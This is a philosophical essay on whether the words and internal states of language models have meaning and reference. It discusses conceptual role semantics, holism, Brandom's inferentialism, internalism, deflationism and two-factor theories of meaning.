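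In one of his examples, settlers on Mars bring a language model trained on Earth. The settlers soon associate "outside" with a deadly vacuum, but the model still produces advice to step outside for fresh air. He says its states track text about a world rather than the world itself, until the settlers' own writing is added to its training data.

The advice would be terrible because it is about going outside. A person on Earth who answered the settlers' letters without knowing where they lived would make the same mistake, and nobody would conclude that the person's thoughts were about nothing. The model lacks up-to-date information and a way to notice that it needs some.

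In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) argues that a theory of grounding may establish what a system's states are about without showing that the system can detect and repair a new error. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory can produce it using a calibrated instrument, whose logs and test standards would expose a mistake. A text-only model can produce it because such numbers are common in reports of this kind. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to correct it against the actual amount of lead.

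He calls this ability *corrective control* and attributes it to the model together with its tools and reviewers, not to the model alone. A model has some corrective control when it runs its own code and reads the error message, but none when it invents a plausible citation from memory, even if the citation happens to exist. This explains much of what is persuasive in the Mars example without implying that the model's states are about nothing.

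### What the state behind "coffee" is about

If the functional account is right, we still need to say which part of a model is about coffee. Fintan Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models*, another contribution to the Brains Blog discussion, raises this question. The initial embedding is a poor candidate for an ambiguous word like "bat", since only the later, adjusted lists distinguish the two kinds of bat. Anyone who claims that "the embedding of 'bat'" represents an animal therefore needs to specify at which stage of the computation it does so.

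*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* argues against looking for a single link between a state and a thing. We judge whether other people are talking about Paris by whether they can tell it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. The paper calls such a pattern a *referential profile*, and proposes that a model stores parts of many profiles across the same numbers and activates the relevant ones in context. This helps explain how a model distinguishes two cities with the same name. The proposal is less plausible as an account of what reference *is*. Kripke's man in the marketplace has hardly any profile for Feynman but still refers to him, so a profile may be evidence of reference rather than a condition for it.

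A model's internal state also doesn't have to be about the same thing as the word it helps to produce. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' states may have "alien" contents, because training rewards different things from human life. The state that leads a model to write "coffee" might track something for which people have no word, such as whatever they are likely to mention when they describe a morning. That state would still be about the world, but not about coffee. The word "coffee" in the model's answer could still refer to coffee because of how people have used it.

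## Accounts of meaning that do without reference

We need to explain how the word "coffee" comes to be connected with coffee only if its meaning requires such a connection. Several theories, all older than language models, deny that it does or give the connection a small role. Wittgenstein wrote that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. In the 1950s Wilfrid Sellars based a theory of meaning on inference, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* credits him with the first systematic version of this approach. Noam Chomsky and his followers look for meaning in the individual mind. Current supporters of these views disagree about whether a text-only model has what their theories require.

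### Postage stamps and forces

On a *conceptual role* theory, a word's meaning is its place in a network of inferences and associations. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that models have probably acquired important parts of this network. One example is "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of paper, but they would also accept stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, and stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference cannot determine the concept. Roughly, people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

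The example is good evidence that we do not understand "stamp" by remembering an image or a list of stamps. It does not count against Lewis, whose intensions cover glass stamps in any possible situation where a post office uses them. Lewis would still need to explain how a speaker grasps such an intension, and knowing what stamps are for is a good answer. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that a person who has the right relations among concepts can determine what a word refers to. If so, the role of "stamp" helps to fix its reference rather than replacing it.

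They take another example from the philosopher Ned Block. Newton's law *f* = *m*·*a* states that force equals mass times acceleration. If a push gives a 2-kilogram trolley an acceleration of 3 metres per second per second, the force is 6 newtons, and the same push would give a 6-kilogram trolley an acceleration of 1. The equation relates the three terms to one another without quite defining any of them. Block points out in *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998) that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems, rather than from definitions in other terms. Most people cannot say what force ultimately is, yet their thoughts about the law are not meaningless.

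The theory is most convincing for words like "and". Someone who infers "*p* and *q*" from the two separate statements, and infers either statement from "*p* and *q*", seems to understand the word fully.

Piantadosi and Hill's title is stronger than their conclusion. They accept that reference plays some part in meaning, but call it "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role, which matters for some words and not for others. In their view, Bender and Koller's octopus has some parts of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like. Many referential theorists could accept this account of what the octopus understands, but they would still reject Piantadosi and Hill's claim that people revised the reference of "water" when they discovered that water is H₂O. Putnam held that the word had applied to H₂O all along.

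### Reconstructing concepts from text

Whether text can teach conceptual roles is an empirical question, and Piantadosi and Hill think the evidence so far is promising. They expect text to contain clues to people's concepts because those concepts shaped it, much as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also mention a 1980 physics paper, "Geometry from a Time Series", which showed that researchers can sometimes reconstruct a system with several changing quantities from a record of just one of them.

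A pendulum illustrates how this is possible. Its state at any moment consists of its position and its velocity, but suppose we record only the position, several times in each swing. A reading of 0 means the pendulum is at its lowest point, but does not show which way it is moving. If the previous reading was 3 centimetres to the left, the pendulum is moving right, and vice versa. Pairs of successive readings therefore contain information about velocity that single readings do not. If we plot the pairs on a graph, they form a loop, as the pendulum's positions and velocities do.

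Text contains what people wrote and not the thinking behind it, but a learner with enough text may be able to reconstruct some of that thinking. The experiments on colours, places and human ratings at least partly support this.

This is the main thing language models add to conceptual role theory. Before them, philosophers could only suppose that a learner might acquire a large network of roles from words alone. Language models have now acquired much of one. But a learner's ability to recover conceptual roles from text does not show that meaning consists only of those roles. The pendulum example has the same limit. The voltage in an electrical circuit can rise and fall in the same way and produce the same loop, so we can't tell from the loop whether it came from a pendulum or a circuit.

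### When every word depends on every other

If a word's meaning is its role, we need to know how much of the role counts. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* distinguishes three answers. According to *atomism*, a word's meaning does not depend on other words. According to *molecularism*, it depends on a small part of the network; for example, "chase" might mean "try to catch". According to *holism*, it depends on the whole network.

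Conceptual role theorists have trouble avoiding holism, because it is hard to say which connections belong to a word's meaning and which are only beliefs about the thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), "squirrel" is connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". If all these connections count, a person who learns something new about Australia changes the meaning of "squirrel", and no two people mean the same thing by any word, since no two people have exactly the same beliefs.

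The consequences are strange. If Anna stops believing that dogs are good pets, her words "dog" and "pet" change meaning, so the sentence she now rejects does not express what she used to believe. For the same reason, she cannot really disagree with a neighbour who still thinks dogs are good pets. The consequences are even stranger for a language model. Every step of training adjusts its weights, so correcting a single mistake about Canberra might change what the model means by "coffee".

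Holists usually reply that people's meanings are similar enough for communication, though never identical. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that this assumes what holists deny. For example, holists might say that two people mean similar things by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals, but the two share that belief only if they mean the same thing by "mammal".

Work on language models suggests a better reply for holists than counting shared beliefs. They could measure similarity of meaning the way English and Spanish embeddings were matched, without starting from any pair of words known to mean the same. But this would not work in every case. Someone who grew up in Omaha and someone who has only heard of it associate very different things with the name, but they can disagree about how many people live there. Their disagreement is easier to explain by saying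 that they are talking about the same city than by looking for a similarity between their networks.

### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom bases meaning on the inferences people *ought* to make instead of the ones they do make. Someone who claims that Leo is a lion is committed to Leo being a mammal. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and of what entitles them to those commitments, much as players keep score in a game. Brandom uses the metal molybdenum to show how this helps with holism. Two chemists may draw different conclusions about molybdenum, but the same norms determine what follows from calling something molybdenum, so they can share a meaning while disagreeing.

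Brandom also explains truth as what good inferences preserve, taking the difference between good and bad inferences as his starting point. Philosophers usually start with truth instead, and say that a good inference never leads from a true claim to an untrue one.

Role theories need a standard for good inferences that does not already rely on truth. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show why. Its rules let people infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, and *q* from "*p* tonk *q*". From "Grass is green" they could infer "Grass is green tonk the Moon is made of cheese", and from that "The Moon is made of cheese". Defenders of role theories reply that a new word must not let people derive conclusions in the old vocabulary that they couldn't derive without it. This rules out "tonk", but it does not help with ordinary words. To know whether "This mushroom is safe to eat" follows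 from "This is a chanterelle", people have to know about chanterelles. Brandom agrees that what follows from a claim about electrons depends on what electrons are like, not just on what people accept, so his norms of inference depend partly on the world.

He distinguishes three versions of the theory, which differ in how much they expect inference to explain:

- *Weak inferentialism*: words need a place in inferences to express concepts, though they may need other things as well.
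- *Strong inferentialism*: a place in inferences is enough, provided that we include the perceptions that entitle people to use a word and the actions that its use calls for.
- *Hyperinferentialism*: inferences from sentences to other sentences are enough.

In strong inferentialism, the version Brandom holds, the meaning of "red" depends both on saying "The light is red" when one sees a red traffic light and on inferring from that statement that the light is not green.

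Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than truth-conditional semantics does. In a footnote, they say that text-only models may fit hyperinferentialism but not strong inferentialism, which would need a model that also takes in images or other media. They consider the difference harmless because their discussion can extend to such models, but it matters for what we can conclude from text-only models. Brandom denies that a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things has the concept, because it responds to the colour but draws no inferences from it. A text-only model can draw the inferences but cannot respond to the colour, so under strong inferentialism, the version Brandom endorses, its fluency does not show that text alone is enough for the meaning of "red".

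Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, disputes this reading of Brandom. He argues that strong inferentialism is circular. It explains "red" partly by the rule that people who see a red ball may say "The ball is red", but to apply this rule we must already know what it is for a ball to be red. Simonelli thinks Brandom's theory is really hyperinferentialist and can deal with perception with more sentences. For example, from "The ball is in front of Nora", "The ball is red" and "The lighting is good", we may infer "Nora sees that the ball is red". A text-only model could learn this inference like any other.

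If Simonelli is right, text-only models fit the theory much better. The circularity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain what "red" means without using the concept, which he says is the inferentialist's aim. But hyperinferentialism, the version that drops the perceptual rule and that text-only models fit best, also has the most trouble connecting language with the world. If we replaced every word in every rule with an arbitrary string, as in the corpus of zilps and morvs, the strings would have all the same inferential relations to one another. Simonelli quotes Timothy Williamson's objection that sentence-to-sentence inferences alone could not explain how words refer to things outside language, as many do.

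It is also unclear whether a model takes part in the game. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a model's output can lead people to keep score even though the model does not. If a chatbot writes that the train leaves at nine, a traveller can treat this as a claim and ask for a source, but the chatbot may not have committed itself to anything. Arai and Tsugawa answer that human feedback works like a sanction, teaching a model which claims it ought to make. They leave open whether models are rational agents in Brandom's sense. An inferentialist might add that speakers choose their words but don't decide what those words commit them to. The sentence about the train would then have its public meaning no matter what produced it, though the norms behind that meaning would still come from people who look at clocks and catch trains.

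### A cat in every dictionary

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík goes further than Piantadosi and Hill. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, calls the referential grounding of words a myth. Trying to ground "cat" in the outside world, he writes, borrowing an image from William Rapaport, would be like adding a real cat to every dictionary. He gives three reasons why pointing at a cat and saying "This is a cat" cannot supply the word's meaning:

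1. Pointing connects a person's representation of the word with a representation of the cat. It enlarges the circle of representations without leading out of it.
2. "Cat" applies to countless animals, whereas each experience is of a particular cat at a particular moment.
3. Each encounter with a cat can change a person's category of cats, so the supposed foundation keeps moving.

Havlík holds that pointing only correlates language with the world and helps speakers coordinate their use of words. He thinks the meaning of "cat" consists in its relations to other expressions across a body of text large enough that adding sentences would no longer change what its words mean. Since language models use words appropriately without pointing, he infers that referential grounding is useful to some speakers but not essential to language.

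Havlík's reasons are effective against the idea that a single act of pointing can give a word its whole meaning, but they do not show that words lack referents. People need representations to see a cat, just as they need eyes, but it does not follow that they see only representations. His second reason resembles the *qua* problem, to which Putnam replied that speakers intend a word to apply to whatever is of the same kind as the sample. Havlík also accepts a correlation between "cat" and cats, which is a large part of what a referential theorist wants.

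Havlík's own proposal implies that "zilp", a word in a text invented by a computer, would mean the same as "coffee" if it had the same relations to other words, even if nobody had ever used it to talk about anything. This consequence is hard to accept. Havlík could accept it, but he also says that "This is a cat" can be true or false depending on what the speaker is pointing at, so he too needs more than a body of text to explain when the sentence is true.

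### Words as instructions to the mind

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition set reference aside because they study the language system in an individual's mind, and doubt that direct links between words and things belong in a scientific account of it. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy use this view, called *internalism*, to reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Baggio and Murphy repeat the philosopher P. F. Strawson's slogan that words don't refer but people do, and describe words as instructions to the brain's systems for thinking, planning and reasoning. On their account, people can communicate because their individual languages overlap, not because they share words that have causal links to things.

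Some of their examples show how little a word's causal history explains. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but they think the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts. They also ask what "here" could refer to in a model's output, since it is unclear where a model is. These are fair limits on Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, which is mostly about names and words for natural kinds.

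Baggio and Murphy use another example to argue that even descriptions of ordinary events have more to do with human cognition than with the external world. John and James are chasing each other. John chases James athletically but not skilfully, while James chases John skilfully but not athletically. Both descriptions seem to be about one event, yet no event can be both skilful and unskilful. A referential theorist could reply that two chases are happening at once, or that a single chase is skilful as something James does and unskilful as something John does, just as one person can be a skilful violinist and a clumsy cook.

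A theory of meaning can do without reference and still deny that text is enough for meaning. Baggio and Murphy deny that words refer, but they also argue that text-only models cannot form intentions of their own and lack the cognitive systems that give human words most of their meaning.

Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to call a language model's claim false if, for example, its biography of Peano says that he taught in Bologna. They admit that this is hard if "Peano" refers to nobody. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* Peano or electrons without referring to them. It is about whatever the same claims would be about if people made them. But then the text's subject still depends on what people use the words to talk about. They also say that a false message about Peano is false according to our internal models of the world. Those internal models can be wrong. Peano taught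 in Turin, and this would be true even if everyone's internal model placed him in Bologna.

An internalist's best answer is that truth depends on what people *do* with words, which a theory of word meaning need not explain. This answer is consistent and fits Strawson's slogan that people, not expressions, refer. But a theory of speakers would still have to explain reference.

### A capital city and an invented citation

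Every theory of meaning that does without reference has to explain what makes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" true and an invented citation false. A language model can invent a citation with plausible authors, a real journal and page numbers. Readers infer from it, as they would from a genuine citation, that the article exists, that the named authors wrote it and that a library could supply it, but the citation is false because there is no such article.

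A conceptual role theorist could say that the citation does have the wrong relations to other texts, because the journal's index doesn't list it. But an index can omit a genuine article or list one that nobody wrote. People consult an index because its entries usually stand for real articles.

Arai and Tsugawa propose a *consensus theory of truth* for models, on which truth depends on what the participants in a conversation come to accept. Their reason is that models have no guaranteed connection with the world. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", a model would probably come to "believe" that they are. But so would a child who had never seen an apple and whose teachers all said the same thing. We would call the child's belief false because it is about apples, and apples are not rainbow-colored. A model could likewise be easy to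 mislead about apples and still have thoughts about them.

The consensus theory also gives the wrong result for the citation, because the article would still not exist even if every rater approved the citation without looking it up. Brandom does not go as far as Arai and Tsugawa, since he wants to explain how the things a claim is about can make it correct or incorrect, regardless of people's attitudes.

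*Deflationism* provides a better answer. It holds that to say it is true that Madrid is the capital of Spain is just to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that truth is not a substantial relation that needs explaining. People need the word "true" mainly for generalisations such as "Everything the Pope says is true". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, conceptual role theorists can then accept that sentences have truth conditions without using truth or reference to explain meaning. The sentence about Madrid is true because of a fact about Spain, and the citation is false because nobody wrote the article.

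This answers the objection that conceptual role theorists have no account of error. It works smoothly because we already understand the sentence about Madrid, but to apply it to a model's sentence, we must first decide that the model's "Madrid" means what ours does. A deflationist can point to the similarity between the word's role in the model and its role in our language. That similarity is enough in practice, but it doesn't settle whether the meanings match when the same role fits two different things.

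### One set of equations, two subjects

For example, many equations in mechanics have the same form as equations in electricity. Inductance, which appears in the table, is a coil's tendency to resist changes in current.

| Mechanics | Electricity |
|---|---|
| force = mass × rate of change of velocity | voltage = inductance × rate of change of current |
| energy = ½ × mass × velocity² | energy = ½ × inductance × current² |

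Someone who knew the equations only as strings of unfamiliar symbols could solve the problems without being able to tell which subject they were about. In English, unlike "voltage", "force" is also connected to words like "push" and "heavy". But those words need an explanation too, and Twin Earth shows that two people's words can have all the same connections and still refer to different things.

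Some conceptual role theorists reply that roles extend beyond language. The role of "force" then includes pushing a stuck door, and the role of "voltage" includes reading a voltmeter. Block calls these *long-arm* roles, as opposed to *short-arm* roles, which stop at a person's skin. Fodor complained that theories based on computation treat the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" like instructions for finding that sentence in a book in the New York Public Library, where a search yields only more words. Long-arm roles answer this complaint because they can include causal chains that lead from the words to Napoleon. But a theorist who gives this reply no longer claims that relations among words are enough for meaning, and a text-only model's words have such a role only if the causal chain can run through other people's writing.

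Other theorists hold a *two-factor theory* of meaning, in which conceptual role accounts for how people understand and reason with a word, and reference accounts for whether what they say is true. Block describes several pairs of sentences that differ in only one factor. Both sentences in the first pair, which comes from the Superman stories, are about the same man, so they differ only in conceptual role.

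| Pair of sentences | Conceptual role | What the subject refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" | different | same |
| "I am happy" and "Ned is happy", said by Ned Block | different | same |
| "I am ill", said by two people | same | different |
| "Water is more greenish than bluish", on Earth and on Twin Earth | same | different |

The table shows why it helps to have both factors. Conceptual role explains why Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies and doubt that Clark Kent does. This is a version of Frege's puzzle about the morning star. Reference explains why two people who say "I am ill" may not both be right. Reference also eases the problem of holism, since two people with different networks can still disagree about Omaha if their words refer to the same city.

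A two-factor theory removes part of the dispute over language models. When Piantadosi and Hill say that models have meaning, they mostly mean conceptual role, whereas Bender and Koller want a connection with something outside language. Both can be right about the factor they have in mind. This may be one reason opinion is so evenly split. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The models' success with conceptual roles does not support Barenholtz's claim that words do not refer, because a two-factor theorist expects that a system can acquire much of one factor without settling the other.

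The remaining dispute is about what connects the two factors, conceptual role and truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore see nothing in the theory to prevent a sentence from having the role of "Water is greenish" but being true only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that conceptual role theorists need not rule this out, and that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces the same question. That is a fair defence of the theory, but for a text-only model that question matters most. Such a model may have learned much of the role of "water", but this leaves open what, if anything, connects that role with water. The history of human use, speakers' intentions and the functions that the model's states acquire in training are competing answers.
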